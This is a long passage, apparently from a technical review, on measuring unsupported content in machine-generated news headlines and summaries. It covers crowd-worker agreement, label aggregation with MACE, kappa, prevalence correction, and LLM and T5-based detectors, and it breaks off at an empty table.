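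A more recent Japanese dataset avoids a similar mismatch from the start. Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026), in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, used BBC articles from the XL-Sum collection. XL-Sum normally treats an article's first paragraph as the summary and the remaining paragraphs as the source text, so facts that appear only in the first paragraph look invented. Tanaka and colleagues recombined the headline and the full article, had three large language models summarise this text, and judged the summaries against it.

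### Comparison with the 35% found by hand

With only the first sentence as the source text, 29.7% of the 1,000 Gigaword headlines had no "entail" majority, compared with 35% of the 300 in Kang and Hashimoto's hand count. The 5.3-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it could be due to chance.

But the 29.7% includes pairs that the judges found incomprehensible or on which all three disagreed. To train their English classifier, Matsumaru and colleagues used the 940 pairs with at least two votes for "entail" or at least two for "non-entail". If they used every pair that qualified, 60 of the 1,000 had no such majority, and 237 (940 minus the 703 entailed pairs), or 23.7%, had a majority for "non-entail". The hand count is 11 points higher, which is more than chance would plausibly produce.

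The clause about derivable facts probably explains part of the gap, because it allows judges to accept additions that a stricter reader would count as unsupported. Majority voting may explain another part, since two of the three judges had to object to a headline for it to count. Kang and Hashimoto may also have counted some unreadable headlines as needing new facts. It seems reasonable to estimate that a quarter to a third of Gigaword headlines go beyond the first sentence.

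### Discarding the pairs that divided the workers

The English classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model already trained on a large general entailment dataset. After further training on 761 of the judged headlines, it labeled 91.7% of another 179 correctly. No comparable entailment dataset existed in Japanese, so Matsumaru and colleagues collected more labels by having five crowd workers judge each of 12,000 pairs from JNC. They kept a pair only if at least four workers chose the same label, either "entail" or "non-entail".

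The classifier used 5,033 pairs for training and 1,678 for testing, 6,711 in total. The other 5,289, or 44%, went unused. Under the stated rule, a pair drops out if the workers split or if too many of them find it incomprehensible. Edited newspaper text should rarely be incomprehensible, so disagreement presumably accounts for most of the 5,289. Matsumaru and colleagues give no breakdown, however, and don't confirm that they used every pair that passed. (Their wording could also mean that four workers had to choose either of the two labels, in any mixture. In that case 44% of the pairs would have needed at least two "incomprehensible" votes, which is hard to believe.)

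Losing 44% indicates a lot of disagreement. If five workers chose between two labels by tossing a coin, at least four would still match 37.5% of the time, and the real figure was only 55.9%. Suppose that all pairs were equally difficult and that each worker independently chose the right label with probability *p*. The share of pairs with at least four matching votes would be

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5(1 − *p*)⁴*p*

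This equals 55.9% when *p* is 0.70. Discarding the divided pairs would then only help. A simple majority of five would be right for 84% of all pairs, and the labels on the kept pairs would be right about 94% of the time. The kept pairs would be just as difficult as the discarded ones, because only chance would separate them.

Workers will mostly agree about an invented place name but split over a loose paraphrase, so the rule removes many of the headlines that are hardest to judge. The test pairs were selected the same way, so the 83.9% accuracy that Matsumaru and colleagues report for the Japanese classifier applies to headlines on which people largely agree. If the classifier did no better than chance on the other 44%, its accuracy on all 12,000 pairs would be about 69%. The English test was much less selective, because it kept 2–1 votes and left out only about 6% of pairs, but its sample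 of 179 headlines is small.

The classifier then sorted all 1.7 million Japanese training pairs, including the kind that workers had disagreed on. It accepted 49% of them, whereas the three judges had found 61.4% of JAMUL headlines entailed by the same amount of text. The English classifier accepted 71%, close to the judges' 70.3%. Perhaps the Japanese classifier rejected many doubtful but supported headlines. The crowd workers may also have been stricter than the judges, or the older articles in JNC may have had less support for their headlines.

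Under this rule, a pair is kept as "entail" if only one worker in five notices an unsupported detail, and dropped if two do. Subtle errors therefore tend to be mislabeled or left out of the data, which also raises the question of how many workers are enough.

Better-qualified judges disagree too. For *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024), researchers at Google had people with journalism degrees label generated headlines in five languages as "support", "neutral" or "contradict". The first two judges agreed only 74.3% of the time. When they disagreed, two more people judged the headline, and the researchers again kept only headlines where a majority chose the same label. About a third of the 11,469 headlines in the finished dataset were neutral or contradictory. The best classifier the researchers trained on it chose the right label about 74% of the time,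 even though the most contested headlines had been removed.

Tanaka and colleagues handled disagreement differently. They had six students judge each of 1,938 sentences from the models' summaries. If only one student objected to a sentence, they labeled it "unresolved" rather than faithful, because errors are easy to overlook. This rule applied to 149 sentences, and another 39 were unresolved because the students who objected disagreed about the type of error. The published dataset includes all six votes for each sentence, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

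One of the 39 concerns a SpaceX launch, which the article describes as the first launch of Americans from US soil in nine years. The summary leaves out "from US soil", which makes it wrong, because Americans had flown on other countries' rockets in the meantime. Five of the six students objected, but two called the error intrinsic, two extrinsic and one a bad paraphrase. On a yes-or-no question, they would have rejected the sentence by five votes to one. Some disagreement therefore comes from the list of labels and is little evidence that the error was hard to see.

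### The support score

To get a rough measure for headlines that nobody had judged, Matsumaru and colleagues counted words:

support score = 100 × (headline words that also occur in the source text) / (all headline words)

They applied it to 1,936 Gigaword headlines written by UniLM, the program with the highest ROUGE scores on that dataset at the time. Half of the headlines scored above 80, and 9% scored below 40. UniLM added "in november" to the headline of an August story about home sales, probably because the source sentence mentioned a tax credit expiring "this fall". It ended another headline with "the detroit news", a newspaper that the source sentence doesn't mention.

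Across 1,936 headlines, the correlation between the support score and ROUGE was 0.189. This is clearly above zero, but far too weak for anyone to pick out well-supported headlines by their ROUGE scores, which account for less than 4% of the variation in support scores. Matsumaru and colleagues take the result to suggest no correlation.

The support score is a poor guide to support because it measures copying. It is practically the same as the coverage that Ladhak and colleagues used. In the invented example of the port that laid off 1,970 dockworkers, the supported headline "Port sheds jobs as grain trade shrinks" shares two of its seven words with the source sentence and scores 29. "Port lays off 1,970 dockworkers after union talks fail" shares five of its nine words and scores 56, although the union talks are made up. The correlation of 0.189 therefore shows that ROUGE is a weak indicator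 of copying. To find out how well ROUGE tracks support, researchers would need human judgements of the same generated headlines.

There is good reason to expect a weak or even negative link. If reference headlines contain unsupported additions, a generator that omits those additions will match fewer of the references' words. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes this effect in XSum's one-sentence BBC summaries. Steering a language model away from unsupported content lowered its ROUGE score, which the researchers attribute to unsupported content in the reference summaries.

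### Training on the accepted headlines

Matsumaru and colleagues trained one headline generator on all the pairs and another on only those that the classifier accepted. Filtering left 2.7 million of 3.8 million English pairs and 0.8 million of 1.7 million Japanese ones. To make up for the lost pairs, they had the second generator write new headlines for the articles whose original headlines the classifier had rejected. They then trained a third generator on the filtered pairs and these new ones together, a technique called self-training.

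| Dataset | Training data | ROUGE-1 | Support score | Accepted by the classifier (%) | Judged truthful by a person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | All pairs | 35.80 | 75.38 | 85.78 | 77.06 |
| Gigaword | Filtered | 35.24 | 77.61 | 91.50 | – |
| Gigaword | Filtered, self-training | 35.85 | 79.91 | 93.56 | 85.32 |
| JAMUL | All pairs | 48.08 | 89.10 | 90.29 | 89.91 |
| JAMUL | Filtered | 46.08 | 90.14 | 95.67 | – |
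| JAMUL | Filtered, self-training | 45.62 | 90.65 | 96.26 | 92.66 |

The generator trained with filtering and self-training often wrote plainer headlines than the one trained on all pairs. For a sentence about suspected militants who shot five men, the generator trained on all pairs wrote "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir". The sentence doesn't name a place, and the reference headline puts the attack in southern Egypt. The generator trained with filtering and self-training wrote "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five".

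The percentages in the last column come from one person who judged headlines for 109 articles per dataset. The number of truthful headlines rose from 84 to 93 on Gigaword (English) and from 98 to 101 on JAMUL (Japanese). The English gain is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +19, and the Japanese gain is 2.8 points, with an interval from about −5 to +10. Both intervals treat the results as independent samples.

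These intervals ignore that both generators wrote headlines for the same articles. In a paired comparison, only the articles where the verdict changed matter. The English gain of nine could mean that nine headlines improved and none got worse, or that 25 improved and 16 got worse. A sign test calculates how often coin tosses would produce a result at least this lopsided. By that test, the gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than four headlines got worse, and the paper doesn't report how many did. The Japanese gain can't be significant however many got worse, because even three improvements and no losses would happen by chance a quarter of the time, counting equally lopsided results in either direction.

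The classifier judged far more headlines than the person did, including 10,000 in English, so sampling error can't explain the 7.8-point gain it measured. But the same classifier was used to choose the training data. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of headline, the generator learns to write more of that kind, and the classifier accepts those too. For English, the person's judgments show a similar gain, which is some reassurance that the improvement is real.

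For Japanese, a follow-up from the same laboratory gives less reason for confidence. Ueki, Hiraoka and Okazaki (植木, 平岡 and 岡崎, 2022), in *記事に忠実ではない訓練事例も活用した見出し生成モデルの忠実性の改善法*, retrained the generators and had one person judge headlines for 100 JAMUL articles. The classifier's acceptance rate rose from 89.2% with all pairs to 95.8% with filtering and self-training, but the person judged 82 headlines truthful in both cases. Across the two studies, 180 of 209 headlines were judged truthful without filtering and 183 with it. If filtering helps on this dataset, the effect is too small to detect with samples of this size.

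The human scores also don't distinguish the effect of filtering from that of self-training, because nobody judged the generator that used filtering alone. The support score rose another 2.3 points on Gigaword when Matsumaru and colleagues added self-training, so self-training probably encouraged copying.

### Using rejected headlines instead of deleting them

Deleting a whole headline because of one word wastes the rest of it. Matsumaru and colleagues suggested that later work could remove only the unsupported part, and Ueki and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the rejected pairs. In the first, they blanked out every headline word that didn't occur in the article and had a language model fill the gaps. The classifier accepted 69% of the rewritten headlines, but many were repetitive, and the generator trained on them produced 80 truthful headlines out of 100. In the second, they left the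 headlines unchanged and put a marker in front of each article to show whether the classifier had accepted its headline. After training, they used the "faithful" marker for every new article. The generator then produced 84 truthful headlines, with a ROUGE-1 score of 48.8 compared with 47.3 for filtering and self-training. The differences between these two counts and 82 are well within chance.

By 2025, researchers could also replace the journalists' text. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small language models summarise news articles and dialogues. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, then marked the exact passages that the source contradicted or didn't support. On CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4o marked at least one passage in 64% of the summaries by the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters,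 and in 17% of those by the largest, which has eight billion.

Their baseline trained only on the clean summaries, which is filtering in Matsumaru and colleagues' sense. The alternative that produced the most consistent summaries also used the flawed ones, as examples of what to avoid. Ordinary training adds −log *p* to the loss for a word with probability *p*. This method instead adds −log(1 − *p*) for each word in a passage marked as unsupported. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives the unsupported word a probability of 10%, and 2.3 if it gives it 90%. For the largest model's dialogue summaries, the average consistency score on a five-point scale rose from 4.58 with filtering to 4.75 with this method.

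GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave those scores, so the result is open to the same objection as the headline classifier's. AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, also improved, from 0.900 to 0.918, but no people judged the summaries. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of GPT-4o's markings is an open question.

Some recent headline benchmarks don't test whether the article supports the headline. The headline task in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) uses 30,461 articles and headlines from two Italian science news outlets. One classifier estimates whether a generated headline belongs to its article, and another estimates whether it looks human-written. A headline that matches the article's subject but gets a number wrong could score well on both.

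In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an LLM judge scores a generated headline for "faithfulness" after receiving the headline and the article. In the prompt, however, the judge is told that it has no supporting source and should use general knowledge to decide whether the headline is likely to be correct. A headline that adds a true fact not found in the article would therefore score well, although annotators following Matsumaru and colleagues' guideline would label it "non-entail".

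## How many workers it takes to catch rare errors

Researchers can discard a headline when workers disagree about it, as Matsumaru and colleagues did with the Japanese pairs that divided five workers. But discarding the hardest cases would distort an estimate of how often a program makes mistakes. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues kept every case in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019) and tested how many workers they needed. More workers helped up to about nine, but even then the crowd and the researchers disagreed about some sentences.

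### Judging a summary sentence by sentence

The summaries came from programs trained on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries several sentences long. Workers saw each summary beside the full article and labelled each summary sentence "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". Falke and colleagues wanted to know whether the article entailed the sentence, but few workers would know that term, so they asked workers whether the sentence was "correct given the information in the article". Contradictions and unsupported additions both counted as incorrect.

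The interface also highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence. This saves workers from searching the article, but it can mislead those in a hurry. One program wrote that Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child", when in the article the duchess is due to give birth and the prince is about to become an older brother. Every word of the false sentence occurs in the source sentence, so a worker who only compares words will accept it.

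The fee was $0.20 per summary, or about 7 cents per sentence at an average of 2.8 sentences. Falke and colleagues merged the workers' labels for each sentence and then applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves, marking a summary incorrect if any sentence was incorrect. Workers therefore didn't have to weigh a bad sentence against several good ones. However, false alarms add up. If the merged labels wrongly reject 2% of correct sentences, a correct summary of three sentences has about a 6% chance of failing.

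### Why rare errors are hard to count

Most of the summary sentences were correct and some of the errors were subtle, so workers had to read very carefully to catch the few errors. Under these conditions, even careful workers can produce a badly inflated error rate.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines are unsupported, and that a worker correctly judges 90% of the unsupported headlines and 90% of the supported ones. The worker flags 90 of the 100 unsupported headlines, but also 90 of the 900 supported ones. The worker therefore reports a rate of 18% instead of 10%, and half of the flags are false. If the true rate were 1%, the same worker would report 10.8%, and more than nine in ten flags would be false.

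Majority voting reduces the problem if the workers make their mistakes independently. This is what happens at a true rate of 10% when each worker is right 90% of the time:

| Workers voting | Headlines flagged (%) | False flags among them (%) | Kappa between the vote and the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 50 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 21 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 7 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.995 |

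Using three workers removes most of the inflation, and using nine removes nearly all of it. But real workers are less accurate than this assumes, and they tend to overlook the same errors.

### Weighting workers by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Falke and colleagues instead merged the labels with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a program that Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues presented in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013). It estimates each worker's reliability from the workers' answers, without needing the correct ones.

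MACE assumes that a worker either tries or doesn't. With probability *θ*, the worker tries and gives the true label. Otherwise the worker ignores the text and answers out of habit, for instance by always clicking the first option. The probability that a worker gives answer *a* when the true label is *t* is therefore

P(*a* | *t*) = *θ* × [*a* = *t*] + (1 − *θ*) × *ξ*(*a*)

where [*a* = *t*] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *ξ*(*a*) is the probability that the worker's habit produces that answer.

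Imagine that Ann, Ben and Carla judge a sentence as either correct or incorrect. Ann's reliability is 0.9, and she picks a label at random when she isn't trying. Ben and Carla each have a reliability of 0.2 and otherwise always click "correct". Ann marks the sentence "incorrect" and the other two mark it "correct", so a majority vote would pass it. MACE compares how probable these three answers are in each case:

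| True label | Ann: "incorrect" | Ben: "correct" | Carla: "correct" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.608 |
| Correct | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

MACE treats both labels as equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the sentence is incorrect is 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.050), or 92%. Ann's label outweighs Ben's and Carla's because they would probably have clicked "correct" whether or not the sentence was correct.

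The assumption that both labels are equally likely fits rare errors poorly. If 5% of sentences are incorrect, the same three answers make it only 39% likely that this one is, so Ann's answer should be overruled. MACE may therefore label a sentence incorrect too readily when only one worker objects.

MACE has to estimate the workers' reliabilities from their answers. It starts with random values, uses them to estimate the true labels, uses those labels to re-estimate the reliabilities, and repeats this 50 times. It does this from 100 random starting points and keeps the solution that makes the observed answers most probable. When errors are rare, the answers provide little evidence about which workers are careful. If 10% of 140 sentences are incorrect, a worker who clicks "correct" every time is right on 126 of them, and only the other 14 distinguish this worker from an attentive one.

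Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on existing crowd answers for which experts had supplied the right labels. In one task, 164 workers judged whether one text entailed the other in 800 pairs. Majority voting got 90% of the pairs right and MACE got 93%. One version of MACE assumes that most workers try either nearly always or hardly ever. Its estimates of workers' reliability correlated at 0.91 with their real accuracy, compared with 0.70 for a simpler method that rates each worker by average agreement with the others, measured by kappa.

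The simpler method did much worse on a task about word meanings, where its correlation with real accuracy was only 0.13. This was because almost everyone correctly chose the same few labels, and kappa counts most agreement as chance when one label dominates. Researchers who screen workers by kappa could therefore easily dismiss good workers when nearly all the sentences are correct.

MACE also assumes that a worker who tries is always right, and it does not account for how hard a sentence is to judge. If most careful workers miss a subtle error, MACE will accept the sentence with high confidence.

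### The test of crowd size

To find out how many workers they needed, Falke and colleagues had two annotators from their laboratory label all 140 sentences of 50 generated summaries. They merged the two sets of labels into a reference standard and collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence. Then they used MACE to merge subsets of the crowd labels and compared the results with the reference standard. Agreement was substantial with at least three workers and levelled off at nine workers, with a kappa of 0.74.

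If the workers' mistakes were independent, nine workers would have come much closer to perfect agreement. In the table for workers who are 90% accurate, kappa reaches 0.86 with three workers and 0.995 with nine. The plateau at 0.74 suggests that adding workers can't remove the remaining disagreements. Most workers may have overlooked the same errors or accepted inferences that the laboratory annotators rejected. The laboratory's labels may also contain mistakes, since they came from only two people.

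The number of disagreements behind a kappa of 0.74 depends on how many errors there were, which the paper doesn't report. If the crowd and the laboratory had each flagged 14 of the 140 sentences, they would have had about 11 flags in common. The crowd would have missed about three of the laboratory's 14 errors and flagged about three sentences that the laboratory accepted. With so few errors, moving a single sentence from disagreement to agreement would raise kappa by about 0.04. The test can therefore show that three workers are too few and that using a dozen adds little, but it can't establish that nine are better than eight.

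### Error rates of three early systems

Falke and colleagues then used nine workers per summary to compare three summarisers from 2017 and 2018, each on the same kind of sample of 100 test articles.

| System | Incorrect summaries (%) | ROUGE-1 | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 8 | 39.49 | 59.7 |
| Hybrid extractive-abstractive | 26 | 40.88 | 72.1 |
| Bottom-up | 25 | 41.52 | 54.4 |

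The pointer-generator had the lowest ROUGE score but by far the fewest incorrect summaries, probably because it copied more of the article's wording than the other two systems did. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the bottom-up system wrote the shortest summaries.

Many errors paired a subject with the wrong part of a sentence. The bottom-up system wrote that "england's premier league clubs" were set to leave Liverpool, but the article was about the national team's right-back. The hybrid system dropped the word "if" from a sentence about police training materials that a judge might approve, and so presented a possibility as fact.

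With 100 summaries per system, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15% for the pointer-generator and 18% to 35% for the hybrid system. The gap between these two is real, but the 25% and 26% are too close to tell apart. The intervals don't account for the workers' mistakes. In the example with 14 flags, the crowd wrongly rejects three of 126 correct sentences. At that rate, about 7% of correct summaries would fail, so most of the pointer-generator's 8% could be false alarms.

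All three systems are long out of date. Huang and colleagues reported 17% for a newer model on the same dataset, but we can't infer a trend from that figure because they used GPT-4o as the judge and had it look for unsupported passages instead of labelling whole sentences.

Falke and colleagues also built 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect version of the same content. Workers chose the incorrect version 16.1% of the time, and the best of five entailment classifiers ranked it higher 32.4% of the time. Choosing between two versions is probably easier than judging one sentence alone, so 90% accuracy may be optimistic for ordinary crowd work. Some of the 16.1% could also come from mistakes in the labels, which also came from crowd workers.

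### A misread kappa

Falke and colleagues needed 12 labels per example to reach a kappa of 0.75 between the merged crowd labels and the laboratory's labels. Kryściński and colleagues, who gave up on crowdsourcing and labelled their own sentences, cited these results to show that the problem was general, but they mistakenly described the kappa as agreement between annotators.

Workers who often disagree can still produce good labels together, because the majority vote becomes more accurate as the crowd grows. If 10% of items contain errors and each worker is right 90% of the time, kappa between any two workers is about 0.39. It is the same with three workers or 300, because a larger crowd doesn't make its members more accurate. But kappa between the majority vote and the truth rises from 0.59 with one worker to 0.995 with nine.

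The misreading makes individual workers look better than they were. For two workers to agree with a kappa of 0.75 in this example, each would have to be right about 97% of the time, and a majority of three would then be almost perfect. The misreading also makes extra labels look pointless, because it suggests that 12 workers achieved only what two good annotators would.

The complaint about cost is better supported. Kryściński and colleagues ran a smaller crowd experiment, paying about $10 an hour, in which workers took 225 seconds on average to check one sentence against an article. At that speed, nine judgements of a single sentence cost $5.62, so crowd labels for the 1,434 sentences that the researchers labelled themselves would have cost about $8,000. A worker who spent 225 seconds on a whole summary in the earlier study would have earned $3.20 an hour, which gives little incentive to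 read carefully.

That smaller experiment did measure agreement between workers. Three people judged each of 100 sentences, half of them consistent with the article and half not. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.16. If all workers were equally accurate on both kinds of sentence and made independent mistakes, kappa on such a balanced set would be

κ = (2*p* − 1)²

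where *p* is the probability that a worker is right. A kappa of 0.16 gives a *p* of about 0.70, the same accuracy that fits the five-worker votes on Japanese headlines. A majority of nine such workers would be right 90% of the time, so it would take all nine to match one of the workers in the earlier example.

Kappa rose to 0.25 when workers also saw passages that the researchers' classifier had highlighted, and the average time fell to 178 seconds. The paper reports a 38% increase in kappa, but the rise from 0.157 to 0.253 is 61%. Workers may have judged better with this help, or they may have agreed more because they all followed the same hint. When other workers marked the relevant article passages without help, the classifier's highlights fell completely inside the marked passages only 65% of the time.

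### Recovering the true rate

If researchers know how accurate their workers are, they can correct the reported rate. Let *π* be the true share of unsupported headlines and *r* the share that workers flag. The workers' sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unsupported headlines that they flag, and their specificity, *t*, is the share of supported headlines that they pass. Flags come from both kinds of headline, so on average

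*r* = *s* × *π* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *π*)

and solving for the true rate gives

*π* = (*r* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

For the single worker who reported 18%, the corrected rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen derived it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

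By the same equations, if workers are equally accurate on two programs' headlines, the reported difference between the programs' error rates is the true difference multiplied by *s* + *t* − 1. This factor is 0.8 for workers who are right 90% of the time and 0.4 for those who are right 70% of the time. Worker error then makes the programs look more similar than they are but, apart from chance, doesn't change which one comes out ahead. If one program's errors are harder to spot than the other's, the worse program can appear better.

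The correction fails when *s* + *t* = 1 because the formula divides by zero. Workers then flag supported and unsupported headlines equally often, so their flags contain no information about which headlines are unsupported. When *s* + *t* is just above 1, the formula magnifies sampling error. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the estimate by ten points.

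The formula can also produce impossible rates. If workers flag 5% of headlines and their specificity is assumed to be 0.90, the estimated true rate is about −6%. Workers with that specificity should flag about 10% even if every headline is supported, so either the sample is unlucky or the assumed specificity is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrects a language model's judgements of whether review comments are similar, replaces negative results with zero. This can hide an error in the assumed accuracy.

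Specificity matters most when errors are rare. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and correcting for these lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. The 2.4% estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no infections to about 10%.

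Researchers now use the same formula for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a judge's accuracy from examples that people have also labelled, and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the final confidence interval. In one of its examples, a 95% interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 human labels, no matter how many answers the LLM judges.

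The correction works even if the labelled examples contain a different share of errors from the material under study, as long as the judge treats each kind of example the same way in both sets. This is useful when errors are rare, because 200 random headlines with a 10% error rate contain only about 20 unsupported ones, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity. Researchers can add more unsupported headlines, but these must be as hard to spot as real errors. If they are too obvious, the judge's sensitivity will look too high and the corrected error rate will be too low.

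A very low reported error rate may just mean that the judge misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that monitored software agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one case it reported no defects. The correction can't help in that case, because a judge that misses so much could report zero for a small sample even if defects were fairly common.

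### Journalists as judges at Google

Researchers can also hire fewer but better-qualified people. In *Why is this misleading?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a team at Google had three full-time raters with journalism degrees judge each of 6,270 generated headlines against a news article. The raters followed a common guideline, and the team used the majority judgment for each headline.

The raters judged 1,934 headlines, or 31%, to be unsupported, which is surprisingly high for errors that Shen and colleagues call infrequent. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the headlines, so the sample may contain more errors than the generator usually made. The generator was also designed to write one headline for a group of articles about the same event, but the raters compared each headline with only one article. They could have judged a headline unsupported because it drew on another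 article in the group. One headline gave wrestling results from 2019 for an article about a show in March 2021, which looks more like a mismatched pair than an invented date.

The researchers used the labels to train a detector called ExHalder. Because 6,270 examples were few for this purpose, they first trained it on large public entailment datasets that include explanations written by people. ExHalder consists of three copies of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters:

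- The reasoning classifier reads the article and the headline, then writes a verdict and an explanation.
- The explainer receives the article, the headline and the correct verdict, and writes only an explanation.
- The hinted classifier reads the article, the headline and an explanation, and gives a verdict.

The explainer makes more training data. The public datasets have one to three explanations per example, and the explainer adds others in different words. Shen and colleagues then repeated the training on 5,190 of the news headlines, using raters' comments on some of them as explanations. To judge a new headline, ExHalder passes the reasoning classifier's explanation to the hinted classifier and averages the two classifiers' probabilities.

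The table shows the results for 731 other headlines. Precision is the percentage of flagged headlines that the raters had also called unsupported, and recall is the percentage of unsupported headlines that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a smaller language model | 73.5 | 71.4 | 31.4 |
| T5, trained only on the news headlines | 82.4 | 76.3 | 66.9 |
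| ExHalder without explanations | 83.2 | 80.0 | 64.7 |
| ExHalder | 84.5 | 82.6 | 67.2 |

Compared with plain T5, ExHalder gives fewer false alarms but finds hardly any more errors, and it still misses a third of them. Its precision would be lower if errors were rarer. The reported figures imply that about a third of the test headlines were unsupported and that ExHalder wrongly flagged about 7% of the supported ones. If only 10% of headlines were unsupported, about half of its flags would be false, and if only 1% were, more than nine in ten would be.

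ExHalder's explanations helped the researchers find mistakes in the human labels. One headline reported that SpaceX was delaying the launch of Starlink satellites, but the article was about a delay in selling shares in Starlink. The raters accepted the headline, but ExHalder rejected it, with an explanation that mentioned the missing share sale. In another case, ExHalder wrongly rejected "till March 31" because the article had "till March end", and its explanation made the mistake easy to recognise.

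Explanations can also be unsupported. In one case, raters rejected without comment a headline about a soap opera character's suicide. The explainer, which had to justify whatever verdict it received, wrote that the character "is in a car crash so he doesn't take his own life". The crash had happened the week before and doesn't rule out a suicide. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. Shen and colleagues suggest that future versions check whether the article supports the explanation.

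### When qualified judges disagree

Google's follow-up, *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection*, used headlines from the same generator and gave raters a list of error types. Some of these types leave much room for judgement. For example, the headline "Comcast to increase internet fees" was written for an article about higher charges for heavy users only. The researchers classify it as missing key information, but a lenient reader could accept it, since some fees are going up.

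The researchers report a kappa of 0.66 for the headlines that went to two extra raters because the first two had disagreed. That figure presumably compares only the two extra raters, since it is too high to describe agreement among all four. The first two disagreed on every one of these headlines, so at most three of the six pairs of raters could agree on any of them. With three labels to choose from, that limits kappa among all four to 0.25.

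Newspaper editors agreed only modestly with one another in a Finnish study. In *Automatic Generation of Factual News Headlines in Finnish*, Koppatz, Alnajjar and colleagues (2022) trained a Finnish version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write headlines. For each of 100 articles, three editors from the newspapers Helsingin Sanomat and Ilta-Sanomat judged four generated headlines and the published one, placed at random among them. A headline was "usable" if it could run with the article and matched the text without misquotations or errors. An editor could therefore reject a headline even if the article supported it.

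By majority vote, the editors judged 89% of the published headlines usable, compared with about 30% of the generated ones. Fleiss' kappa for this question was 0.38 on the generated headlines and −0.02 on the published ones. The editors' individual acceptance rates imply that any two of them gave the same answer about 72% of the time for generated headlines and 71% for published ones. Kappa was lower for the published headlines because the editors accepted so many of them that chance alone would produce 71% agreement.

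Koppatz and colleagues attribute the modest agreement on generated headlines to errors that are hard to detect. The three editors found 22%, 37% and 43% of the generated headlines usable, so a study with only one of them could have reported an error rate anywhere from 57% to 78%. The editor who accepted the fewest generated headlines also accepted the most published ones, 91%, so this editor wasn't simply stricter than the others. They may have noticed more real errors, or may have been better at recognising which headline a journalist had written.

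## Unsupported versus false content in one-sentence BBC summaries

An unsupported headline may still be true. Most judges in the earlier studies had only the article to go by, so their labels don't show how often this happens. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), annotators marked every part of a summary that the article didn't support. They then checked the summaries with marked words against outside sources and found that few were true.

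### Marking the unsupported words

The summaries came from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's introductory sentence serves as its reference summary, and the rest is the source text. Because the summary is a single sentence worded differently from the source text, a program can't do well by copying from it, and a judge has little to check.

Maynez and colleagues took 500 random test articles and five summaries of each. One was the BBC's own, and the other four came from programs: a pointer-generator, a convolutional network and two transformers, one of which started from the pretrained language model BERT.

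Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs. They were fluent in English and had practised on other articles in two pilot studies. The researchers told them to ignore the quality of the writing and to label each unsupported passage "intrinsic" if it misused material from the article or "extrinsic" if it added something new.

One article reported that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. A program called Khan the "former London mayor". The researchers class this as a contradicting (intrinsic) error because the program wrongly combined words that each have a basis in the article. Another program called the Conservative candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an unsupported (extrinsic) addition because no Nigel appears in the article. The year 2016 in the BBC's own summary is also unsupported, although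 it is correct.

The two labels describe where the material came from, which isn't quite the same as whether the article contradicts it. The paper's only explanation for the Khan example is that the article doesn't confirm he had been mayor. By a strict entailment test, the phrase would then be an unsupported addition.

The annotators agreed well. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.16 for the untrained crowd workers of Kryściński and colleagues. Kappa was calculated word by word, so agreement on a long passage counts for more than agreement on a short one. The marked passages averaged six to eight words.

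| Summaries by | Contradicting error (%) | Unsupported addition (%) | Either (%) | Either, but true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
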